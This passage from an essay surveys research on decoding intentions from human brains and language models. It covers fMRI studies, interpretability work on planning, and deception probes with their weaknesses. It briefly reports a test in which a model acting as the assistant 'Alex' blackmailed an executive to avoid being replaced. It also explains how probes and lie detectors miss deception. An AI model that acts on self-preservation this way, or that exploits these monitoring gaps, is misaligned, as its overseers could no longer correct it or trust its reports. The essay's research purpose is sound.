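| Contingency plan: "If attacked, one option is to retaliate" | May prepare, to keep the option available | Still has to decide whether to use the plan |
| Prediction: "If attacked, I would probably retaliate" | May take precautions against it | May try to stop itself |
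| Bluff: "If attacked, I will retaliate", said insincerely | Wants others to think it is prepared | Doesn't retaliate |

Bratman's account works well for these cases. A conditional intention settles what to do in one possible situation, while a contingency plan leaves that open. A military planner can therefore work out a response in detail and hand it to someone else for a decision.

An inspector could simulate an attack for a restarted copy of a program. That might expose a bluff, but it wouldn't reliably identify a contingency plan, because the copy might not decide to retaliate until it receives news of the attack.

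Deterrence raises a further problem, because having an intention can be useful even if carrying it out would be pointless. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated this with a puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you receive the money in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

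Kavka thought it would be very hard to win the money, because you can't intend to do something that you know you will have no reason to do. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, disagree. If Kavka is right, a person could promise to drink the toxin, imagine drinking it and desperately want to intend to drink it, and an accurate scanner would still detect no intention.

### Reading a secret choice

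No scanner comes close to Kavka's, though one experiment has a title that suggests otherwise. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people as they secretly chose whether to add or subtract. Each trial went as follows:

1. The word "select" told the participant to choose one of the two operations.
2. The participant kept the choice in mind for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds.
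3. Two numbers appeared, and the participant added or subtracted them.
4. Two seconds after the numbers, a screen showed four possible answers. One was correct for addition and one for subtraction, so the participant's answer revealed the choice.

The answers appeared in random positions, so participants could not prepare a particular finger movement during the delay. Haynes and colleagues trained classifiers on seven of each person's eight scanning runs and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each run had been tested. In the most informative area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the classifiers were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

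The result is real, but the 71% is the accuracy for labelling patterns that each summarised about 16 choices on average. The researchers combined the 32 trials in each run into one pattern for addition and one for subtraction, and the classifiers labelled those patterns. Accuracy for reading a single secret choice would probably be lower.

The study also compared two intentions. Participants intended to do something on every trial, so the classifiers learned to distinguish what they intended, not whether they intended it. Someone who merely imagined adding might produce the same pattern as someone who had decided to add. To test this, the researchers would have needed trials in which people thought about adding without intending to do it.

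The medial prefrontal area distinguished addition from subtraction only during the delay, while an area further back did so only during the calculation. This suggests a link between the medial prefrontal area and planning, because if it simply represented the concept of addition, we might expect it to keep doing so while people were adding. But it might still represent an option that someone has in mind, whether or not they have chosen it.

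### About to imagine a movement

Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, tried to decode which movement ten people were about to imagine. An arrow showed them whether to use the left or right hand. They then waited for a cue before imagining themselves reaching for, grasping and lifting a tool. During the 1.5 seconds before the cue, classifiers identified the hand with 63.1% accuracy from the posterior parietal cortex and 61.9% from the premotor cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Once people began to imagine the movement, accuracy in these two areas rose to between 79.9% and 91%.

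Classifiers trained on eye movements or on the electrical activity of arm muscles did no better than chance, so small movements probably don't explain the result. But a left arrow looks different from a right arrow and may draw attention to a different side, so the classifiers behind the result could have been detecting the instruction.

Ruiz and colleagues also tried to distinguish waiting to imagine a movement from imagining it, and reached 85.9% accuracy in the premotor cortex. This is closer to telling two attitudes apart, since the movement was the same. However, waiting always came first, so the classifiers may have detected the stage of the trial instead. This explanation is more plausible because they performed above chance in all eight areas tested, including one that researchers don't usually associate with movement.

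The participants intended to imagine something. The novelist does too, so a decoder that did not detect that she was imagining would mistake her for the planner.

### Leanings and decisions

In the best-known experiment on decoding choices, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) claim to predict choices before people are aware of making them. People in a scanner watched a letter that changed every half second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made their decision. They reported making 88.6% of their decisions within the last second before the movement.

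Classifiers could predict which button people would press from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, 7 seconds before the decision. Because blood oxygen responds slowly, Soon and colleagues estimate that the underlying neural activity preceded the decision by up to 10 seconds. The accuracy was modest. A later review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, puts it at 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

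In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. They scanned 12 people and analysed the data from 11. Prediction accuracy peaked at 57% just before the decision, and the earliest successful predictions came about 7.5 seconds before it.

Critics suggested that the classifiers were detecting traces of the previous choice, because people who try to choose spontaneously still fall into habits. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) confirmed that a person's last choice was enough to predict the next one with about 62% to 64% accuracy, which is about as well as the brain scans did. But classifiers trained to identify the previous choice from the same brain signals failed, which is good evidence against the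 critics' explanation.

*Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review of this research, describes the result as an unconscious process having already "decided" while the person still thinks the choice is open. The low accuracy doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a classifier could be right 57% of the time for either of two reasons. The brain might have made a firm decision that the scanner can barely detect. Or the scanner might be detecting a slight leaning perfectly well, and people with that leaning go on to press the other button 43% of the time.

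Bode and colleagues found some evidence of a gradual process. The activity patterns became more stable and more informative as the decision approached, then stopped being informative afterwards. The researchers compare this to a diffusion process, in which a signal drifts until it crosses a threshold and triggers a decision. They describe the early activity as an unconscious part of an evolving intention. On Bratman's account, it isn't yet an intention, because nothing is settled until the signal reaches the threshold, and it may still drift the other way.

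In a press release that Medical Xpress (2008) republished, the researchers on the 2008 experiment said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared. An inspector who treated such signals as intentions would accuse many minds that were about to decide against the attack.

### Known options and unknown plans

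Philosophers call selecting between two equally good options picking, and selecting for a reason choosing. Pressing the left button instead of the right is a clear case of picking. The person has nothing to deliberate about and, if asked Anscombe's question "Why?", could say little more than "no particular reason". Someone making a plan has reasons, and has to find means and fit them together.

Picking also makes decoding much easier, because the researchers know both options in advance and have recordings of each. The classifier only has to determine which set a new recording resembles more. If a participant in the arithmetic experiment had secretly decided to multiply, the classifier would still have output "add" or "subtract". A plan with ten steps and five possibilities at each step could take 5¹⁰ forms, or about 9.8 million, which is too many to record examples of each. In Live Science's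 *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes says that this work could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers first have to observe people having each kind of thought.

A decoder might avoid this problem if an intention produced the same brain pattern in every context. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* tested this with fMRI. Classifiers could still recognise an intended action when people had a different reason for choosing it, but not when they were in a different context. The evidence that the patterns don't carry over between contexts was only anecdotal to moderate, so a larger experiment might find patterns that do. Still, a decoder trained in a laboratory might fail to recognise the same intention elsewhere.

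These experiments also concern actions a few seconds away. Ruiz and colleagues call the states they decoded immediate intentions, and distinguish them from prospective ones, such as planning today to go on holiday later. A ban on thinking towards weapons would mostly concern prospective intentions.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can look for plans in a language model without choosing two options beforehand, and they can alter the plans they find. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

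The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead have started the line without planning its ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last word.

They then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a line that ended in "green", with the earlier words changed so that the new ending made sense. This is strong evidence that the model was using the features to construct the line.

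It also fits part of Bratman's account, because the target word shapes the steps that lead to it. It is less clear that the model had settled on a word. "Rabbit" and "habit" can't both end the line, so activating both at the line break looks more like considering two options than intending two endings. "Habit" was also available when the researchers removed "rabbit". An inspector who found the features for "habit" active in the original run would have been wrong to say that the model intended to write that word.

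There is a deeper difficulty in distinguishing this plan from a prediction. A language model's activations at a token depend only on the text so far. If a user had written both lines of the couplet and asked the model to comment on them, with the same text up to the line break, the model would have had the same "rabbit" features there, even though it wasn't going to write the second line. A person reading a poem anticipates rhymes in much the same way. When the model is writing, its prediction controls what it writes, so we can reasonably call it a plan. But a decoder couldn't determine from the activations at the line break whether the model was writing or reading.

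### Whether the model meant to say it

Lindsey investigated whether a model uses such a state to judge its own output. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

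Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations as it read the original sentence, before the answer appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as its own, and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Using 50 pairs of sentences and words, he counted how often the model disowned the answer under three conditions: no added vector, a vector for the word in the answer, and a vector for some other word.

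The matching vector reduced that rate when he added it in a range of layers around the middle of the network. Adding it after the answer, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the model was checking something it had computed before the answer. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed it to some extent.

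Lindsey says the model checks its prior "intention", by which he means a stored prediction of the next word. This is much weaker than intention in Bratman's sense, because it involves no search for means and doesn't commit the model to anything afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the added vector made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so "bread" seemed a natural answer when the model looked back at it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out the crudest version of this explanation, but a model could copy every word and still associate the sentence with bread.

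On either explanation, the experiment is evidence against relying on confessions. The model claimed to have intended a word that the researcher had chosen, and gave a reason for it. If an inspector asked a digital mind whether it had meant to take a step towards a weapon, even a sincere "yes" might be wrong.

### Plans longer than a sentence

The rhyming plan covers one line, and the stored prediction in Lindsey's test covers one word. A software agent working on a project for several days may write out its reasoning, save notes, start new sessions and pass tasks to other programs, and its plan could be spread over all of these. In one session, the agent might decide on an attack with a pathogen and write "order the equipment" in a file. In the next, it could read the file and place the order without representing the pathogen.

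The agent may also never have a complete plan. As Bratman points out, people commonly settle on a goal and work out how to reach it later. Someone reading the agent's activations might find only the goal on the first day and only a step towards it on the third.

The notes could be part of an intention as well as evidence of it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. They argue that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he uses the notebook as other people use their memories. By the same reasoning, an agent's file could hold a standing intention between sessions, when there are no activations to decode.

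The novelist's files would also describe an attack step by step, so the text alone isn't enough to show intent. It also matters how later sessions use the file. An inspector could change one step and see whether the next session acts on the change or just revises a chapter. Editing a file is much easier than altering activations, and anyone can read the file. But the agent might not write everything down, and it could describe a harmful step in harmless words.

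An agent might also behave as if it had a stored plan when it has none. If each session starts with the same weights and similar instructions, it could work out the same course of action from scratch every time. An inspector could test for this by changing the situation enough that a fresh calculation would favour another option, but not enough to make an agent with a settled plan reconsider. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense should tend to carry on, while one that recalculates should switch. Switching wouldn't make the agent safe, since it could arrive at a new attack as easily as it arrived at the first.

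## Imagining, pretending and representing someone else's aims

Of the three innocent minds in the pathogen example, the novelist's is the hardest to tell apart from the planner's. She may work out how the pathogen reaches the city, who releases it and how they avoid arrest, all from the villain's point of view. To clear her, a decoder would have to show that she is only imagining the attack, or that the plan she has in mind is the villain's rather than her own.

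### What separates imagining from believing

In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), Velleman points out that believing and imagining both involve regarding a proposition P as true, which desiring doesn't. He argues that they differ in purpose. A believer regards P as true in order to get the facts right, so evidence against P is a reason to stop. Someone who imagines P has another purpose, such as entertainment, and can continue regardless of the evidence.

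This distinguishes the novelist from someone who believes there is an outbreak, but not from the planner, whose intention doesn't depend on such evidence either.

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich described how a mind might keep imagination separate from belief. Their model has the usual boxes for beliefs and desires, plus one for whatever a person is imagining. The reasoning that works on beliefs can also work on the contents of this box. Their main example comes from Alan Leslie, who had an adult and a child pretend to pour tea into two cups. The adult then turned one cup upside down and asked which cup was empty. The child chose the overturned one, although both were empty and dry. The child used ordinary knowledge about cups to work out what had happened in the game, without believing there was any tea.

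On this account, imagined premises don't combine with desires to guide action as beliefs do, so a thirsty child won't rely on the pretend tea. But the child may still lift the cup and sip. Nichols and Stich explain this by the child's real desire to behave as she would if there were tea in the cup. Velleman finds such explanations too detached. He thinks a child playing at being an elephant can be moved by the imagining itself.

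If Velleman is right, evidence that a state guides behaviour doesn't show that it is a belief or an intention. A language model playing a villain is like the child, because its pretence produces its output. If the model can send emails or run programs, a step it takes in character can do as much damage as one it intends. An inspector should stop both, though only the intended step might break a ban on intentions.

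Imagination can also affect people who know that they are imagining. In a study by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people who put a "sodium cyanide" label on a bottle they had seen filled with sugar were then less willing to drink sugar water made from it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler has used cases like this to argue that imagination and belief are not completely separate. The effect here is a feeling of reluctance, which is very different from carrying out an imagined plan. But whether someone's detailed fantasies have become a plan can be a serious question, as it was in the prosecution of the New York police officer Gilberto Valle.

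### Imagining and seeing

Seeing something and imagining it activate many of the same visual areas in the brain. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) investigates how people tell the two apart. Participants looked for a faint striped pattern in visual noise while imagining stripes at either the same angle as the pattern or a different one. They were more likely to report a real pattern when the angles matched, especially if their imagery was vivid.

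If the brain kept track of what it had imagined and discounted it, imagining the pattern should have made people less likely to report it. Dijkstra and Fleming propose instead that the brain combines the two signals and compares the result with a threshold:

total strength = signal from the eyes + signal from imagination

Suppose the threshold is 10 and a faint pattern contributes 4. With weak imagery of strength 3, the total is 7 and the person reports no real pattern. With vivid imagery of strength 7, the total is 11 and the person reports a real one. Imagery of strength 11 would produce the same report even if the screen showed only noise.

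In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues looked for this process with fMRI. The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, including when they were wrong. The judgement was also associated with activity further forward in the brain, in the anterior insula. A decoder that read only the visual area might therefore confuse a vivid mental image with something faintly seen. Reading the judgement as well could help it tell them apart.

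This is good evidence that the brain represents both what it pictures and a stance towards it. But that stance is a judgement about whether something is really there now, and the planner and the novelist would both judge that the outbreak isn't happening.

Imagined actions seem more relevant. Pilgramm, de Haas and colleagues (2015), in *Motor imagery of hand actions*, asked 20 people in a scanner to imagine squeezing a bellows, pointing at targets on it, or bending and stretching their fingers, and recorded their forearm muscles to check for real movement. Using activity in motor, premotor and parietal areas, classifiers identified the imagined action more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. But these classifiers, like those for secret arithmetic, only compared cases with the same attitude, so they could identify what someone was imagining but not that the person was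 only imagining it.

### Trying to speak and speaking silently

The best evidence that an intention to act has a decodable sign comes from people with paralysis. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. Implants like these can turn attempts to speak into text. The researchers tested whether they could also decode inner speech, in which someone says words silently without trying to move.

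Researchers have decoded words that people said silently to themselves. They began with seven short words, for which guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a classifier identified 72.6% of the words she said silently and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud. With training on inner speech, the system could also decode whole imagined sentences in real time. It got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong for three participants using a 50-word vocabulary. For the two who also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

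The researchers found that silent and attempted words had similar patterns of activity, but the activity was weaker for silent words. A decoder trained only on attempted speech therefore recognised some inner speech. This raises a worry about privacy, even for inner speech that participants weren't asked to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely in response to a prompt, most of the decoded sentences were gibberish.

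To look for a difference between trying to say a word and only imagining it, Kunz and colleagues mixed both kinds of trial at random within the same session, since brain recordings drift over time. They then calculated

motor-intent direction = average activity when attempting the words − average activity when imagining them

The two kinds of trial were clearly separate along this direction. When the researchers removed it from the recordings, a classifier confused attempted and imagined versions of the same word much more often, but identified the word itself about as well as before. So the recordings contained information about the stance (attempted or imagined) that was largely independent of the word. The inspector in the pathogen example would like to have the same kind of information about intentions.

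The result is also hard to explain as a by-product of movement. One participant could move only his eyes, so he looked the same whether he was trying to speak or staying silent, but his brain activity differed.

The researchers used the difference between attempted and inner speech to protect privacy. They trained a decoder on both, labelling all the inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, it decoded attempted speech as accurately as before and mostly ignored inner speech, though they have not yet tested it in live use.

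However, the direction only indicates that someone is trying to say a word, not that they mean it. An actor who says "I will release it tonight" while playing a villain is trying to speak just as much as a planner who says it to an accomplice, so the implant would presumably treat them alike.

A person can also intend to communicate without intending to move. Some participants preferred to use the implant with inner speech because trying to speak is tiring. They intended the computer to output their silent words but weren't trying to move, so the absence of motor intent no longer showed that a thought was private. The researchers therefore let the user unlock the system by silently saying a keyword, a method that relies on the user's cooperation. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time.

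Timing is again the main limitation for a ban on thinking. While the planner is still silently working out what to do, they would have no more motor intent than the novelist. The experiment makes it more plausible that some attitudes have their own signal, but it gives little reason to expect the same signal in a plan for next month or in a mind without a body.

### Whose emotion, and whose plan

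A decoder that could recognise an intention would still have to identify whose it was. A novelist may represent a character as intending to release a pathogen, and a defender may represent an attacker as intending the same thing. "Intention: release the pathogen" would accurately describe part of what both the novelist and the defender have in mind.

Emotions in language models raise the same problem, and researchers have studied them in more detail. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed variation that also appeared in neutral text.

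These vectors come from stories about fictional characters, but they also affect what the model does as an assistant. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating that rises the more often the model prefers it. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the model seems to use much of the same machinery to represent a character's emotion and to produce its own behaviour. It is therefore risky to assume that what a model represents while writing fiction won't affect what it does elsewhere.

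Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the vectors as representing whichever emotion matters most for the current or upcoming text, rather than tracking one individual's emotions over time. While Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to representing Claude's.

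A test in which the model could resort to blackmail shows how quickly a vector can switch from representing one character's emotion to representing another's. An early version of the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when the model, as Alex, considered its own situation and decided on blackmail. A monitor that reported only "desperate" would have flagged both moments without distinguishing the executive's desperation from Alex's. Adding the vector raised the rate of blackmail above the usual 22%, so it influenced the model's behavior.

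Sofroniew and colleagues also report separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. This is closer to what an inspector needs, because the same emotion is represented differently depending on which speaker has it. But a speaker is a role in a conversation. If Claude is speaking as Alex, the present speaker is Alex, and the representation doesn't show whether anything beyond the character has the emotion.

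Information about the holder may also be spread across several positions in the text. A language model can use its activations from earlier words, so it could infer that the executive was desperate by combining "desperate" at one position with his name at another. A probe that reads a single position would miss this.

The evidence is more direct for beliefs than for aims. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues used stories in which something changes without a character noticing. They trained probes to read from a model's activations both what was true in the story and what the character believed, and found that altering the activations changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs. This suggests that models can represent a belief together with its holder. But the "self" in the title refers to an all-seeing view of the story,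 so the probe doesn't identify what the model believes outside the story. Beliefs about where an object is are also easier to label than aims, because the text contains a right answer.

### Playing a role without believing it

A model playing a character says things the character believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also starts to represent those things as true. They used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general character types from past eras. For each, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

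They measured truth with a linear probe, adjusted so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

Merely prompting the model to be Darwin made it speak convincingly as him but barely moved its representation of truth. Training gave more varied results. The table shows those for Llama 3.3 70B:

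| Training | Shift from false towards true | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In deeper character training, researchers train a model on a written account of the character's outlook and then have it reflect on itself as that character. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, occurs when a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too.

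These results look like a version of the separation that Nichols and Stich described. A prompted model can reason and talk as Darwin while still representing the ether as false, and more intensive training can erode that separation. But the comparison between rows isn't exact, because they differ in content as well as training. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

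The probe might also be detecting how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the trained characters defended higher-scoring statements more often. The defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The relationship is real but too loose for an inspector to use it to judge a single statement.

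The experiment is about beliefs, but an inspector would mostly worry about goals. A model could play a terrorist without changing its view of the facts, because the terrorist and the assistant may agree about how the world works.

### Deception probes and fiction

An inspector could also ask the novelist whether she means to carry out the plan, and check her answer with a lie detector. Several research groups have built probes to detect lies.

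In a common method, researchers present a true statement to a language model as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then train a probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model was given. Since the statement is the same both times, the probe can't rely on whether it is true.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of innocent ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a problem in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, which is still useful but leaves more than a quarter of deceptive replies undetected.

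*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play, and sometimes flagged completely honest replies. One reason may be that the standard pair of instructions tells the model to "pretend" to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The training examples therefore include a model told to play a deceiver, but never one trying to deceive anybody. A probe trained on them would probably flag some of the dialogue a model writes for a villain in a novel.

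Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. They interpret this as a sign that the probes capture an intent to deceive, but we would also expect this result if the probes were largely detecting which instruction the model had received.

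They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-purpose probe reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each collection gave 0.797, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results. On one collection, where models under pressure contradict facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means it tended to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

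A deception probe should also not flag honest talk about lying. A model that explains how a fraud worked represents deception without deceiving anyone. A result in *AgentDecept* (2026) suggests how a probe could go wrong here. The researchers ran records of software agents at work through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activations. On records from Google's Gemini, the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, which is impressive for a monitor that reads an agent's output. But GLM was only reading about what Gemini had done, so the probe was detecting one model's representation of another's deception. If used to check whether a model is itself being deceptive, a probe like this might wrongly flag one that is only reading about deception.

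The same experiment again shows how much detection can depend on the threshold. The probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when the researchers let it flag 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when they let it flag 1%.

### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on role-play directly. They had three language models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This gave them 8,916 answers, each true or false by the assistant's standards.

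Every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the same instruction, as if the character had given them. A third test separated truth from following instructions. For example, the researchers asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a wrong answer in square brackets with a right answer in round ones.

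These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
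| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below 0.5 once the instruction was the same. All five earlier probes in the table failed the obedience test, because they scored falsehoods that followed instructions as more honest than truths that disobeyed them. These probes could easily miss a model that lies because its instructions tell it to.

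The researchers designed the last probe to avoid this mistake, so its perfect score on obedience was expected. Its 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because it wasn't trained on any. Together with the results from Sturgeon and colleagues, this score suggests that models playing a role usually still carry information about what is true outside it. But there are probably other confounders that nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the characters.

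In one of those tests, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express this belief. Some probes were completely unaffected by Nora's belief, with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe trained on role-play scored 0.640, so its readings probably depended partly on what Nora believed. Researchers can use this test to measure whose attitude a probe detects.

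von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the ordinary assistant's view as a lie, even if the model says it in character. They have a sensible reason, which is that a false claim can mislead a user whatever lies behind it. But by this standard the novelist lies whenever her villain says something false. A perfect score would mean that a probe could recognise the falsehood, and the inspector would still need a way to tell pretending from deceiving.

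### Knowing which cases are real

To train or test a detector for real deception, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. To label a case as strategic deception, a researcher must already know what the system believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

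Behaviour that looks deceptive can have simpler causes than an intention to deceive. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. If it just keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to fool them. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned only a habit.

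Role-play makes the labels even less certain. One prompt in MASK, which tests whether models stay truthful under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The response looks much more like someone writing a scene than someone trying to deceive a president, yet MASK would count it as dishonest.

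A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect went away. So "I am Qwen" might be a sincere mistake in the first case and a pretence in the second. Because the two prompts are nearly identical, they would make a good matched pair for testing whether a decoder can tell believing from pretending.

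Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven families of models trained to hold a secret belief and lie about it. They found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a model trained to deny something may have learned only to deny it.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked each one's beliefs in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One model secretly believed its user was a woman. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, *allée*, and explained why in its reasoning. But when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it said it had no information. This is unusually good evidence of a lie, because the model used the belief in a task where nobody had asked about it.

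The detectors did badly on these models. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When they prompted the original models to lie, the typical detector based on activations or word probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, such detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose secret was readable there.

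Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity they can't fully escape. To prove that a model is lying, they have to detect its real belief, so they can test detectors only on lies they already know how to expose. They conclude that lie detectors may still be useful alongside other evidence, but can't support a confident claim about what a model believes. An inspector would need such a claim to rely on the novelist's denial, or to use a planner's denial to convict him.

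## Decoders that describe a mind in sentences

Most of the decoders described so far output a score or a list of words. A newer kind describes a model in English sentences, and might use phrases like "plans to" or "believes that". Such a sentence gives both an attitude and its proposition, as an entry in Chalmers's thought log would. If the verbs were reliable, an inspector could use them to tell a mind that "plans to release the pathogen" from one that "imagines a character releasing the pathogen", which the other methods can't do. But a language model writes these sentences, and it might use a verb because the phrasing is common, whatever the mind's actual attitude is.

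### Asking questions about activations

One early method is LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a language model writes a prompt, a question and the correct answer. The prompt gives a different model, the target, some attribute such as a goal or a persona. The researchers give the target this prompt, record its activations, and train a decoder to answer the question from them. In one training example, a user has asked an assistant for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

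This works around the shortage of labels for goals, because the researchers know what they told the model to do. But like the deception probes, a decoder trained this way could learn to report whatever the prompt asked for.

Karvonen and colleagues extended the approach in *Activation Oracles* (2025), training on about a million examples. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that takes activations and any question about them as input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the main faults of current oracles: they invent things, give vague answers, and may rebuild the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that answers from rebuilt text is no better at recognising an attitude than someone reading the transcript.

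The question put to a decoder can also supply the attitude that the decoder reports. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked an oracle whether a model "believes" it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compared how strongly the oracle favoured each answer. Both answers assume that the model has a belief about this, and the oracle could not answer that the model was merely processing text that looked like a test.

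### From activations to text and back

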